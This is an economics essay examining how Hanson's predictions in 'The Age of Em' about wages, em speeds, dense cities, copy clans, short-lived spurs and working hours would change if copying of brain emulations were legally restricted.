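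Hanson's own review also weakens the link between high wages and slavery. Overcoming Bias puts slavery today at about 0.3% of the world's people, mostly in debt bondage, although wages in much of the world are far above subsistence. Hanson attributes this partly to strong states, better credit markets and complex jobs, and expects many of these trends to continue among ems. The review treats control of a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights. In complex jobs threats damage motivation, so an owner usually does better by letting the worker choose how to live and collecting a debt or a share of earnings. At a wage ratio of 10, such a debt could take nearly $9 an hour. If high wages did bring back bondage, it would probably look more like this arrangement than like labor forced by threats.

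A wage gap makes slavery profitable, but slaveholders also have to avoid getting caught, and an em is far easier to hide than a person. The temptation comes from the price of the work, so it is the same whether the $9 legally goes to ems, permit holders or the tax office. A limit on hardware, however, would remove the profit, because a slave would need a computer that rents for almost $10 an hour. Anyone who could build computers in secret could still profit.

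### Catching illegal copies

Many illegal copies would be volunteers. Hanson told io9 that business people would evade a high minimum wage by running hidden copies of themselves, and that stopping them might require draconian enforcement.

The profit from an illegal copy is the market wage for the hours it works, minus the hardware cost of all the hours it runs, including rest. This profit grows quickly when the copy runs fast. A hidden kilo-em gets through 24,000 subjective hours in a calendar day. If it works for 12,000 of them and rests for the others, and hardware costs $1 for every subjective hour, the figures are as follows. The last column shows the fine that would cancel the profit if inspectors had a 1% chance of finding the em each day, and so took 100 days on average.

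| Wage ratio | Profit per calendar day | Fine needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | nothing | nothing |
| 3.2 | about $14,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10 | $96,000 | $9.6 million |
| 100 | about $1.2 million | $118 million |

A person with one stolen file could run thousands of such ems. Hanson warned in 1994 that if an upload lost a single copy to pirates, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves in hidden corners. He suggested that uploads might prefer physical skulls that self-destruct if someone breaks in. He also thought that covert copying might go on even under a world government, perhaps hidden by cryptography. In the book, he adds that regulating copying would take global coordination, which would depend on strong surveillance that is hard to manage.

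Bostrom and Shulman start from the same facts and conclude that societies will have to manage copying. A universal basic income would fail quickly if anyone could create new claimants at will, and unregulated copying could produce minds with miserable lives. They want society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers, and they mention minimum wages among the laws that might have to be enforced there. To protect privacy, a digital mind could inspect everything, report only whether it found a crime, and then erase its memory of the inspection. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that nobody gains votes by making them.

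They concede that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. A commenter on Overcoming Bias also points out that inspection disturbs a computation and can leak secrets, that no general method can tell what an arbitrary program will do, and that some forms of encryption let a computer run a program without revealing it. These are serious difficulties for an inspector who has to recognise an em by reading code. They matter less if the law requires owners to register large computers and account for what runs on them, because an inspector can then treat any unexplained computing as a violation.

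### Four groups of predictions

Restricting copying affects wages directly and other things only indirectly, so its effect on each prediction depends on how that prediction was derived. The predictions fall into four groups.

- **Speed-based** predictions follow from fast hardware. The typical em's 1,000-fold speed is the obvious example.
- **Copy-based** predictions follow from the existence of many copies. They include the enormous clans and the spurs that do most of the work.
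- **Wage-based** predictions follow from low pay, as the 12-hour working day and the return to farmers' values do.
- **Selection-based** predictions follow from choosing only the most productive people to copy. This is why the book compares ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

Many predictions belong to more than one group. The claim that 1,000 clans earn most of the wages depends on copying to make the clans large and on selection to make them few. The kind of restriction also matters. A limit on copies per person would force employers to hire far beyond the best thousand people. A limit on total effective labour could instead make employers choosier than in Hanson's book, because each permitted hour is worth more when a better worker fills it.

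## Would minds still run fast and crowd into dense cities?

Ems can run fast because of how a brain works. Billions of neurons operate at the same time, and each is slow, usually taking at least 20 milliseconds to react. Suppose one processor can simulate 1,000 neurons at their natural pace. An em at human speed then needs 86 million processors. With 86 billion, each processor has a single neuron to look after and finishes in a thousandth of the time, so the em runs 1,000 times faster on 1,000 times as much hardware. (This ignores the time that processors spend passing signals to one another.)

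In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates how much faster than brains emulations could run. Nerve fibres carry signals at between 0.5 and 120 metres per second. Circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. The fastest circuits he cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needs 10,000 of those cycles to compute whether a neuron fires, it runs about a million times faster than the neuron. The 10,000 is a guess, and Hanson adds that the limit could be lower if energy and cooling are expensive.

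Adding processors is a cheaper way to speed up an em than running each processor faster, which uses more energy per operation. In *A Future Of Pipes* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects computers after about 2035 to use circuits that waste less energy per operation the more slowly they run. The cost of one operation is p/s + q × s, where s is the speed of each processor, p is the price of hardware and q is the price of energy and cooling. This cost is lowest when the two terms are equal, so half the budget goes to hardware and half to energy and cooling. Doubling s from that point halves the first term and doubles the second, which raises the cost per operation by 25%. Using twice as many processors at the original speed does the same work without raising the cost per operation.

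The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, except at very low and very high speeds. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a very slow em still needs memory to store its mind, so slowing it further eventually saves very little. Hanson expects cost to rise faster than speed above about a million times human speed, with an absolute limit at perhaps a billion times. Between these extremes, a subjective minute costs about the same at any speed, so cost can't explain why a typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed instead of 10 or 100,000.

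### Why about 1,000?

Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that his best estimate is roughly 1,000, and in *Variations*, another chapter of the book, he puts most ems within a factor of four of that. He bases the estimate on the work ems do.

The most general reason to run ems fast is to reduce coordination. Two ems who share a project have to keep telling each other what they are doing, while one em running twice as fast can do both halves alone. The drawback is that the fast em has to switch between tasks and is less specialised. In Overcoming Bias' *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson suggests that the trade-off would often be worthwhile in design and management. One very fast em might write an entire large program, or fill the top thousand management jobs in a big firm. Speed also helps in a race against a rival project, and in a negotiation, where the faster side has more time to think.

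Running slowly also has a drawback, because a slow em's job changes before its career ends. If the economy doubles every month, an em at 100 times human speed lives through 12 doublings in a 100-year career, and the economy is about 4,000 times larger when it retires. A kilo-em, at 1,000 times human speed, lives through only 1.2 doublings. A person who works for 45 years today lives through about three, and an em would need to run at about 400 times human speed to have a career that stable.

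Distance limits how fast ems can run, because signals take time to cross a city and the wait feels longer to a faster em. Ems who often talk to each other also need similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to cluster, with each common speed about eight times the next lower one.

None of these reasons depends on low pay. A manager who keeps a whole project in one head avoids the same number of meetings whether paid $1 or $10 an hour. But the argument about careers does depend on fast growth. If restricted copying slowed the economy until it doubled once a year, an em would need to run at only about 33 times human speed to see no more than three doublings in its career. Races would also be less urgent. Coordination and bargaining would then be the main reasons for speed, and they give ems a reason to run about as fast as distance allows.

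### Could restricted copying make ems faster?

Ems could still run fast, even if the law closes the loophole of running a limited number of ems faster. *Variations* predicts that typical speeds will slowly fall during the em era, because signals take longer to cross growing cities. A limit on labour should instead raise speeds by making cities smaller. A city with a tenth as much hardware, at the same density and building height, is about 3.2 times narrower, so its ems could run 3.2 times faster and notice no more delay than before. That would take a kilo-em from 1,000 to about 3,200 times human speed, still within Hanson's factor of four.

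High wages also make expensive hardware easier to justify. Suppose running an em at very high speed raises its hardware cost from $1 to $1.50 per subjective hour. With free copying, this raises the price of labour by about 50%. If the em earns $10 an hour, adding the extra 50 cents raises the price by only 5%. This matters mostly for the fastest ems, since 1,000 times human speed is probably far below the point at which costs start to climb.

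Rest might speed up too. Hanson expects ems usually to run faster during leisure than at work, partly so that they are away for less time. A kilo-em that takes 12 subjective hours off is gone for 43 seconds, or about 5 seconds if it rests at eight times its working speed. Where the law permits only a few copies of a specialist, an employer may not find another to fill in, and so has more reason to pay for fast rest.

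The engineer Keith Henson goes much further and imagines nearly everyone running about a million times faster than a human, because thinking fast is sexy. In *Henson On Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that ems don't reproduce through sex, so competition would select against spending heavily on it. He adds that ems might not be able to afford to run that fast. This second reply is weaker, because his own cost rule implies that an em working a million times faster can also earn a million times as much per calendar hour. Both replies are somewhat less convincing when wages are high, since ems have money to spare and competition selects less strongly against extravagance. But ems still have a reason to run at speeds close to those of their coworkers, because they need to coordinate.

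### How close would they have to be?

Hanson's figure of 15 kilometres comes from human reaction time, which is about 0.1 seconds. If a reply arrives within that time, a virtual meeting feels immediate. A kilo-em experiences 0.1 seconds in 0.1 milliseconds of calendar time, during which light travels 30 kilometres. The signal has to go out and come back, so the other em can be at most 15 kilometres away. In general,

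distance = speed of light × acceptable delay / (2 × em speed)

where the delay is in subjective time. The answer depends heavily on how much delay ems will accept. Henson allows two subjective seconds, which he treats as the limit for something like a telephone call.

| Em speed, relative to a human | Reach if replies take 0.1 subjective seconds | Reach if they take 2 subjective seconds |
|---|---|---|
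| 1 | 15,000 km | 300,000 km |
| 250 | 60 km | 1,200 km |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 300 km |
| 4,000 | about 4 km | 75 km |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 300 m |

These distances are upper limits, because real signals travel more slowly than light in empty space and equipment adds delays. Even so, kilo-ems who tolerated a telephone-like pause could spread over an area the size of a small country. The 15-kilometre figure applies to work that needs quick back-and-forth, so it doesn't mark the edge of the city.

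Wages don't appear in the formula, but they affect how much a delay costs. Density here means hardware per square kilometre, and size means the number of ems in a city. Suppose every kilometre between colleagues wastes a fixed share of their working time. If e, the elasticity of demand for em labour, is 1, then a wage ratio of 10 requires cutting labour to a tenth. With the same number of cities at the same density, each city is about 3.2 times narrower, but an hour of an em's time is worth ten times as much. Each em therefore loses about 3.2 times as much money to distance and has more reason to move closer to colleagues. If e is 2, labour must be cut to a hundredth, cities are ten times narrower, and the two effects cancel. Density becomes less valuable only if e is above 2.

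This calculation no longer applies once a city is small enough for everyone in it to talk without noticeable delay. After that, packing the hardware closer together has no benefit unless the ems also run faster.

### Would richer ems want more room?

People who get richer often buy bigger houses and gardens, which spreads a city out. An em's virtual house takes up no land, however large. Ems with physical bodies need little space. Hanson gives a kilo-em a body about a millimetre tall, and at that scale a mansion 30 metres across would be about 2 centimetres across.

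A dense city doesn't feel crowded to an em living in virtual reality, so there is much less reason to spend a pay rise on leaving it. Hanson lists cities that aren't dense enough among the em world's likely market failures. This fits the usual argument that when someone moves closer, the neighbours benefit too but don't pay for it. A rich em could still want a larger share of the physical city, perhaps to keep its hardware away from a neighbour it doesn't trust. It could also take more leisure, which uses hardware without adding to the supply of labour.

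### Heat and repairs

Computers packed this tightly produce so much heat that Hanson expects pipes carrying cooling fluid to fill roughly half the volume of an em city. He argues that the city could still keep growing if the pipes branch like blood vessels, even though the volume that produces heat grows faster than the surface through which fluid can enter and leave. By his account, each time the city doubles in volume, the pipes take up only a fixed extra fraction of it, while the economic gains from a larger city grow faster than that.

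A reader on Overcoming Bias pointed out that if the fraction of a city's space taken up by cooling pipes keeps rising, pipes must eventually fill the whole city. The reply was that engineers can change other things, such as the pressure, so that the cost keeps growing slowly even when the space runs out. Either way, restricted copying makes cooling easier because there is less hardware to cool.

Cooling makes dense cities possible, but cheaper cooling elsewhere can also draw ems away from them. Another reader pointed out that companies such as Google put data centres where power and cooling are cheap, near dams or in Iceland. If energy and cooling make up half of an em's hardware cost of $1 an hour, a remote site that halves them would save 25 cents an hour. With free copying that is about a quarter of the price of labour, but at a wage of $10 it is only 2.5%. High wages therefore make employers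 less willing to move ems away from good colleagues to save on energy and cooling.

Physical upkeep has the opposite effect. Somebody has to replace broken processors and mend the pipes, and this work is painfully slow to a kilo-em. A truck that takes 15 minutes to bring a part from 15 kilometres away arrives after more than ten subjective days, however well the em is paid. Hanson therefore expects very local production.

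### Why would the cities be so large?

Nothing so far implies that most ems live in a few cities, since they could form thousands of small, dense ones. Hanson bases his view of city size on the economics of human cities. His *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) reports that doubling a city's population tends to raise productivity by 10% per person, with 21% more patents and 11% shorter roads per person. But it also brings 12% more crime and 34% higher costs from traffic congestion.

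The best size for a city depends on the balance between these gains and losses, which has changed before. In the farming era, towns of a given size together held about three quarters as many people as towns half that size. In rich countries today, the totals are roughly equal, because crime, disease and transport are now smaller problems. Ems would concentrate even more in large cities because most of their meetings would be virtual. Ems running at kilo-em speed or slower could meet anyone in the city without moving their brains, so a larger population would add much less traffic. Hanson concludes that most ems might live in a handful of huge cities, or even one.

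Restricted copying reduces the number of ems available to fill the cities. Hanson projects em communities of about a trillion from a trend in which each era's typical group is roughly the square of the last. That trend is weak evidence because it has only three points, and a law that permitted only a billion ems worldwide would rule the figure out. Restricted copying doesn't bring the traffic back, and it doesn't obviously change the balance between gains and losses, since high wages raise the value of both extra output and wasted time.

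Smaller cities would be less productive. If labour fell to a tenth and the number of cities stayed the same, each city would be a tenth of the size, a loss of 3.3 doublings. If each doubling of a city's size raises productivity by 10%, its ems would produce about 27% less per hour. Employers could avoid some of this loss by moving the remaining ems into fewer cities. Restricted copying could therefore make the largest city smaller while increasing its share of the world's ems.

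### Do ems need cities at all?

Several critics doubt the argument for cities regardless of wages. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan objects that telecommuting has done little to make human cities larger, and asks whether being virtual removes most of the social reasons to live near others. He isn't sure what urban concentration would mean for ems. Readers of Overcoming Bias raised similar doubts, and one argued that cheap communication should encourage ems to disperse unless they ran fast enough for signal delays to matter.

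In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies to Caplan that virtual reality is a nearly perfect substitute for meeting in person, but only at close distances, because fast ems notice the delay across a city. He also estimates that perhaps 20% of ems do physical tasks, and notes that all ems run on hardware that needs physical support. He tells the blog's readers that tightly clustered data centres are cities, and that ems have a reason to clump as long as shorter distances reduce the expense or delay of communication.

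The reply about delay is a good one if ems are fast. The economist Edward Glaeser told the Richmond Fed that urban growth depends on both technologies that pull people together and ones that push them apart. For humans, video calls are the second kind, because they work almost as well from another continent as from the next street. But a kilo-em who asks a friend 10,000 kilometres away a question waits at least 67 subjective seconds for the answer. At ten times human speed, the wait would be less than a second, and Hanson's case for dense cities would have to rely mostly on physical work and upkeep.

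His answer to Henson seems to weaken the delay argument a little. He says that the size of human cities has depended less on talk delays than on how far people can commute in an hour. Ems hardly commute, so delay may well become the main drawback of distance for them. But he also says that cultures have held together despite delays of weeks, which suggests that ems in distant cities could still do plenty of useful work together.

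The evidence for the gains from clustering is thinner. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, notes that Hanson's book supports its claim about clustering with a popular article on the size of Amazon's data centres. He says em cities may be large for similar reasons, but that this doesn't follow from the size of the data centres. Measurements of human cities are better evidence, though it isn't clear that they apply to ems either. *The cloud-like geometry behind city scaling* (Santa Fe Institute, 2021) describes research that traces the effects of city size to the fractal geometry of cities. If the gains depend on how people fit into streets and buildings, ems who meet in virtual rooms may not get them. This is a problem for Hanson's prediction whether or not wages are low.

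Ems would still run fast if copying were restricted, and their typical speeds would probably rise somewhat unless growth slowed a great deal. They would also still crowd into dense cities, provided they stayed fast and did work that needs quick conversation. The cities would be smaller than those in Hanson's book because there would be fewer ems, but most ems could still live in just a few of them.

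## Would there still be clans of copies and workers made for one task?

The best tax lawyer in a city today can't take every client, so the second best and even the hundredth have plenty of work. Copying removes this limit. Suppose the best lawyer is 3% more productive than the runner-up, roughly the gap Hanson estimates in *Boost For Being Best*, and both cost $1 an hour to run. An employer who needs another lawyer gets more work per dollar by copying the best one again. Once free copying has pushed the best lawyer's wage down to $1, the runner-up earns about 97 cents an hour, less than it costs to run. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that even with ten billion humans available to scan, employers would want only the few best.

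If the same thing happens in every occupation, a small number of originals, which Hanson puts at about 1,000, supply most of the world's labour. There would be more than one because nobody is best at everything and employers have reasons to spread their hiring. In a post on cooperation and specialisation, Overcoming Bias predicts that em firms and cities will avoid relying too heavily on any one clan, whose members might favour each other over the firm. But 1,000 is a round guess, and Hanson lists a much larger number of viable clans as a possible variation. He also expects big clans to have an advantage that has little to do with talent, because everyone knows what a "John" is like to work with and common clans discriminate against rare ones.

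At high wages, hardware costs no longer keep the runner-up out of work. If the best lawyer earns $10 an hour, the runner-up could earn about $9.70, nearly ten times its hardware cost. It loses the job only if it has to compete for something scarce, such as a work permit, and the best lawyer's copies can outbid it.

### What would clans do for their members?

Hanson expects clans to handle finance, legal liability, politics, wage bargaining and shopping. Besides paying for training, a clan can invest in the firms where its members work. If a member harms somebody, the clan is liable, which spreads the cost as insurance does. This liability also gives the clan a reason to police its members, and in the book's *Introduction* Hanson expects this to make ems fairly trustworthy.

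Clans would also give advice. Suppose 10,000 copies of one woman have taken jobs at shipping firms and 7,000 asked to leave within a year. When the next copy gets such an offer, that record would give her a better forecast than any careers adviser could. Hanson imagines this advice as life coaching from a voice in the em's head. He adds that work teams may develop such distinctive cultures that statistics from copies in other teams become less useful.

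Hanson thinks that clans bond better if their members avoid meeting directly, and that ems will prefer to have only one member of each clan at any social occasion.

### Why would copies trust one another?

Copies start with the same loyalties, so a clan can learn about all of them by testing one thoroughly. They then diverge as they gain different experiences. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that a clan could prevent this by ending each copy after a short time and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state. This only works if the copies are willing to end. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. However, the survey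 question involved a single successor, whereas an em that agrees to end for its clan may leave behind only sibling copies.

Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms, which are groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. When wages only just cover hardware, a superorganism with even a modest productivity advantage can outbid ems who care mainly about themselves, and those ems can no longer afford to run. This part of the argument depends on low pay. At a wage ratio of 10, a self-interested em that is 20% less productive still earns eight times its hardware cost, so it can survive if it has a secure right to work.

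In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that ordinary property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. A copy can agree to the terms of its life before it exists, including what happens when it can no longer pay to run. He also points out that a clan that keeps going back to one saved mind loses what its members learned in different jobs, because nobody can merge their minds. He concedes that workers copied from the same trained em will coordinate a bit more easily.

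Identical members can still have opposed interests. A commenter on Overcoming Bias gave the example of a new technology that a whole clan has to learn. The cheapest option may be to teach one member, switch off all the others and give their jobs to copies of that member. Members with an ordinary wish to stay alive would vote against this. Their similarity doesn't help here, although Hanson had argued that it makes clans a best case for an organisation that its members can control. Each member has a separate life to lose, and high wages make that life more comfortable.

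### Which restrictions would break up the clans?

A limit on copies per original human would do it. Suppose the law allows a billion ems in total, all running at the same speed, and also caps the number from each original. If the best person in the world is 4.5 times as productive as the median, the middle of Hanson's range, each standard deviation of ability adds about 26%. If every job rewarded the same talent, employers choosing from 8 billion people would get these results:

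| Copies allowed per original | Originals needed | Productivity of the least able em hired (median person = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 1.3 |
| 10 | 100 million | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 2.4 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3.4 |

The real losses would be smaller because people are good at different things. But the first two rows describe a world without clans in Hanson's sense. Ten copies make a group the size of a family, which is too small to insure its members against much or to advise them well. Asking a million copies whether they enjoy a certain kind of job would give the clan's share to within about a tenth of a percentage point, while asking ten could give an answer that is off by 30 points.

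Clans survive a limit on total em labour if people can trade the permits, because employers then give the scarce places to the most productive ems. With a billion ems in 1,000 clans, the average clan has a million members. That is a thousandth of what it would have with a trillion ems, but still plenty to provide insurance and advice.

Tradable permits would also change which clans get hired. Suppose a newcomer is 5% more productive than the best existing em but needs 20% more hardware. With free copying, the newcomer costs $1.14 for work the existing em does for $1, so nobody hires it. If each working hour also needs a $9 permit, the newcomer costs $9.71 for work the existing em does for $10, so it gets the job. Employers would care more about ability and less about hardware needs, which could leave even fewer clans at the top.

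But ems keep almost none of the high wage if they have to rent their permits. If they own permits that they can't transfer, employers can't replace them with copies of somebody better, and the size of each clan depends on how the government first handed out the permits. A clan that owns tradable permits and shares the income among its members could give them high pay and still grow by buying permits from weaker clans. Each permit would be worth a lot to the clan, because an em that works 12 hours of every subjective day for 100 years works 438,000 hours. At $10 an hour, with hardware costing $2 per hour worked (including the time the em rests), it would clear about $3.5 million over its career, compared with nothing under free copying at a wage of $2.

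Clans would still exist if copying were limited by an agreement among them. A clan might be good at keeping its side of the agreement because, according to Shulman, a group with shared and stable values could hold down its numbers to keep profits high without going to court.

### Duplicates without low wages

In the notes *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, the writer Gwern Branwen imagines a world in which humans reproduce mainly by biological cloning. Each clone has to grow up and go to school, so trained workers can't be produced quickly. This world still has many of the features of em clans, and nothing in the notes requires wages near subsistence.

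Clones in this world are deeply loyal to their clans. Each clan gradually settles into the occupations that suit it, because it can recruit and train its members cheaply and reliably. Clans run their own schools, where teachers who have taught thousands of nearly identical pupils know what the next class will misunderstand. Older members pass on advice about health, films and how to cope with the clan's particular weaknesses. A clan prone to coeliac disease might always cook without gluten, so a member who left might not hear of the problem until they fell ill.

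Branwen expects a clan to learn about itself efficiently, because comparing near-identical people removes much of the noise from an experiment. A clan might run 10 to 100 times as many experiments of the same quality as an organisation with equally many unrelated people. The results may not apply to anyone outside the clan, which would make them hard to steal but would also slow down science in general. Shulman similarly argues that the more a training method for ems depends on one person's quirks, the greater the advantage to that person's copies.

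Branwen also expects considerable disagreement within clans, because political and religious views are only weakly heritable, and lists members turning against their own clan as one way the arrangement could fail. Low-earning clans die out if cloning is expensive, but a clan can earn less than its rivals without being poor.

All this is speculation, and identical twins are the nearest real evidence for it. Twins share genes but not memories, while copies of an em share everything up to the moment of copying, so em clans should start out more alike than Branwen's clans of clones. The clone world lacks anything that requires copying an adult mind, such as a worker who exists for only one task.

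### Workers who last an hour

An em with an hour's worth of contracts to check can split off a spur, a copy that does the checking and then ends or retires. A spur made in the morning from a rested em needs no sleep or leisure. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, which matches the savings from not having to run an em through the 12 or 16 hours a day it would spend resting. The drawback is that the original learns nothing from the spur's work except what the spur writes down.

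Shulman also notes that human productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so an employer could save a copy of an em at its best and start every short task from that copy. He thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the em could first read the background material, and the employer could then save a new copy to start from.

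Spurs are also useful for keeping secrets. *Rules*, a chapter of Hanson's book, suggests using them for confidential legal advice and for private police inspections like those Bostrom and Shulman propose. Two ems who don't trust each other could each send a spur into a sealed "safe" that releases only a single yes or no.

The effect of restricted copying on spurs depends heavily on what the law counts. The table below assumes that hardware costs $1 an hour, that a permit costs $9 an hour if the law licenses hours, and that an ordinary em works 12 of every 24 hours.

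| What the law limits | What happens to spurs |
|---|---|
| Every copy ever made | They disappear, because a permit buys one hour of work instead of 438,000 |
| Ems running at one time | They spread, because a fresh spur can take over the permit whenever one ends |
| All subjective hours, including rest | They still halve the cost, from $20 to $10 per hour worked |
| Subjective hours of work only | They save about 9%, from $11 to $10 |
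| Every copy ever made, with short-lived copies exempt | They take over most work, and the limit fails |

Hanson expects spurs to do most em work even when the law doesn't favour them, so exempting them, as in the last row, would leave most of the labour market unregulated. The price of an hour's legal work would fall back to about $1, and only ems in jobs that require them to remember the previous day would still earn high wages. A government that counted every copy might still add this exemption, because a copy that lasts an hour hardly seems like a new member of the population. Exempting spurs only for particular purposes, such as police inspections, would do less damage, but employers would have a strong incentive to describe their contract checkers as inspectors.

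Of these, a limit on working hours is closest to this scenario's definition of restricted copying, and it makes the advantage of spurs much weaker. If rest saves only 9%, an employer may prefer a worker who learns from the task. But starting rested is still just as useful, and it is worth more in dollars. A spur that does 50% more per hour than a tired worker produces $15 of work for each permitted hour instead of $10.

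High wages could even turn spurs into a luxury. Suppose an em may sell 12 hours of work a day and the law lets its spurs work those hours. If the em does the work itself, it earns $120 and pays $24 for a full day of hardware, which leaves $96. If it sends 12 one-hour spurs instead, it pays another $12 for their hardware. A whole day off would then cost it an eighth of the $96, provided the spurs agreed to do the work.

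In a review of the book on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow doubts that ems who are really like humans would want a short life and a long retirement. Hanson replied in the comments that he relies less on ems being rational than on culture, which can pressure people into accepting what is needed of them. Fortnow's doubt is harder to dismiss when wages are high. With free copying, an em that refuses to make spurs costs twice as much to employ as one that agrees, and soon loses its job. Under a limit on working hours, refusing costs about 9%, plus whatever the employer loses by using a less rested worker. An em with $8 to spare for every hour it works may well decide it can afford to refuse.

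### Train once, copy many times

If a million tax lawyers share a $1 million training bill, each owes $1, or one hour's pay at a wage of $1 an hour. If the law cuts their number to 100,000 and the wage rises to $10, each owes $10, which is still one hour's pay. If most of the training bill is em teachers' wages, and those have also risen tenfold, each copy might owe ten hours' pay, which is still trivial over a career. But if the law allows only one lawyer per original, that lawyer must repay the whole million, which would take about 29 subjective years with $8 left over from each hour worked.

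Hanson adds that employers want predictable workers but widely varying trainees, since they can copy the best trainee and ignore the rest. Shulman imagines thousands or millions of copies of one em, each taught differently, with the most successful becoming the template for the next generation. A law that counts every copy would make such experiments very expensive. Exempting trainees creates the same problem as exempting spurs, because an employer could keep its junior lawyers in training indefinitely and sell what they produce. To prevent this, the law would have to count any hour whose output somebody sells, whatever the employer calls it.

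Employers would copy whole teams for a similar reason. A team that works well together has already got through its early arguments and misunderstandings, and its copies would start with that history. In what Hanson calls mass-labour markets, where many employers need the same kind of team, team members would start together, mostly socialise with each other, and retire or end together. In niche markets, they would join and leave separately.

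If each original can be copied only a set number of times, a team can be copied only until one member reaches the cap. The firm would then have to replace that member, and the new team would no longer be a copy of the old one. Tradable permits would remove the cap on each original, but a firm that needed ten permits for a team and won only nine still couldn't copy the whole team. Combinatorial auctions would suit team permits well because a firm could bid for all ten as a package. Hanson discusses these auctions as a way to allocate things like city space. Restricted copying might still make copied teams less common, because with fewer ems, fewer kinds of work would need the same team many times.

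Clans, shared training and copied teams all need many copies, but those copies don't have to be poor. A limit on total labour with tradable permits could leave all three in place, while a tight limit on copies per person would end them at any wage. Spurs, the workers made for one task, depend more on low wages, because much of their advantage comes from avoiding the cost of rest, which matters far less to an employer when labour is expensive.

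## How long would ems work each day, and how long would a career last?

An em has to pay for its hardware while it rests as well as while it works. If hardware costs $1 an hour, an em earning $2 an hour has to work 12 hours of every subjective day to stay alive, but one earning $10 an hour has to work only 2.4.

*The Age of Em* predicts a working day of perhaps 12 subjective hours, which Hanson explains by wages close to subsistence. A wage of $2, twice the hardware cost, would fit that figure exactly. But he also allows wages of up to four times hardware cost, at which an em could support itself by working six hours, so low pay can't be the only reason. Stamina is probably another, since Hanson says in Future Thinkers' *FTP030*, a podcast interview, that an em might work for 8 to 12 hours and then need 12 to 16 hours of rest. Twelve hours is thus close to both the least a poor em must work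 to support itself and the most it can manage.

At a ratio of 10 these limits are far apart, so an em can choose how much to work. The podcast's host asked why ems would spend most of their time working if a few hours a week covered their energy needs. Hanson answered that wages would fall too as ems multiplied. He then imagined regulation strict enough to raise wages tenfold, and thought that even this world wouldn't be very different from the one in his book. Whether that holds for working hours depends on how much ems would choose to work.

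### What would an em do with the money?

Higher pay affects hours in two opposite ways. If an em's wage rises from $2 to $10 an hour, it gives up $10 instead of $2 for each hour it takes off, which encourages it to work more (the substitution effect). But it also needs the money less, which encourages it to work less (the income effect). Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Ems have unusual reasons to prefer time to money. A virtual villa costs almost nothing, so an em can have most material luxuries without working longer. Other people's time is expensive, because a music teacher is also an em earning $10 an hour.

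On the other hand, an em can put off its leisure until it retires. Twelve hours of work at $10 an hour leaves $96 after paying $24 for the day's hardware, enough to run for another four days without working. A year of such days pays for four years of retirement at the same speed, even with no interest on the savings. An em that expects its mind to become uncompetitive has a good reason to work long hours while it can.

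A 12-hour workday would also leave an em more free time than it would leave a person. In an Overcoming Bias post on working 80 or more hours a week, Hanson quotes 2010 time-use figures for Americans aged 15 and over, including those without jobs. On weekdays they slept for 8.4 hours and spent 4.3 hours on housework, shopping, grooming and meals, most of which an em could skip. An em that works for 12 hours and sleeps for 8.4 has 3.6 hours left, only about an hour less than these Americans spent on leisure and sport.

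Ems may also enjoy their work. *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work* (Epstein and Kimball, 2021) uses a theoretical model to show that hours can stay roughly constant as wages rise, even when the income effect outweighs the substitution effect, if jobs become more pleasant. Hanson's ems work in comfortable virtual offices, and employers copy people who like to work, so this condition seems easy to meet.

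### What do richer people do now?

People have worked 12-hour days before. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson responds to a worry about docile workaholics by noting that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Over a six-day week, that is 11 to 12.5 hours a day. German History in Documents and Images' *Daily Hours of Work (1800–1914)* gives even longer days for Germany in the middle of the century, 14 to 16 hours, up from 10 to 12 in 1800. Historians disagree about whether American hours also rose. Whaples reports one estimate that farm workers' hours grew by 11 to 18 percent between 1800 and 1850, but also cites the view that Americans had always worked from first light to dark.

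These figures show that ordinary humans can keep up such hours, but the workers were mostly poor, so they don't show what people do when they have a choice. Hours fell as countries grew rich. According to Our World in Data, workers in most early-industrialised countries worked over 3,000 hours a year in 1870, and annual hours have since fallen by nearly 60% in Germany and about 40% in the UK. The same percentage cuts would shorten a 12-hour day to about five hours in the German case and about seven in the British.

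Comparisons between people today suggest a much smaller effect. *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) uses household surveys from 48 countries. Adults in the poorest third of countries work 28.5 hours a week on average, against 18.9 in the richest third, but about three quarters of that gap comes from differences in how many people have jobs. Wage workers whose wages are 10% higher work only about 0.9% fewer hours. If ems followed that pattern, raising the wage ratio from 2 to 10 would shorten a 12-hour day to about 10.4 hours. Shortening it to 2.4 hours would require an effect about 11 times as strong. In the richest countries, including the United States, people with higher wages work as many hours as others or more.

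Economists also disagree about whether higher incomes shortened the working day. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, Bick and colleagues modelled how people choose their hours and concluded that income effects matter more than taxes. In *How Much Does the World Work?*, Gethin and Saez (2026) used surveys from 160 countries and found that income explains only a small part of the variation in hours. Hours are longest in middle-income countries. American adults aged 20 to 59 average about 30 hours of paid work a week, as they did in 1900, because men now work less but more women have jobs. Gethin and Saez attribute the shorter hours in rich countries mainly to labour regulation and the spread of formal employment.

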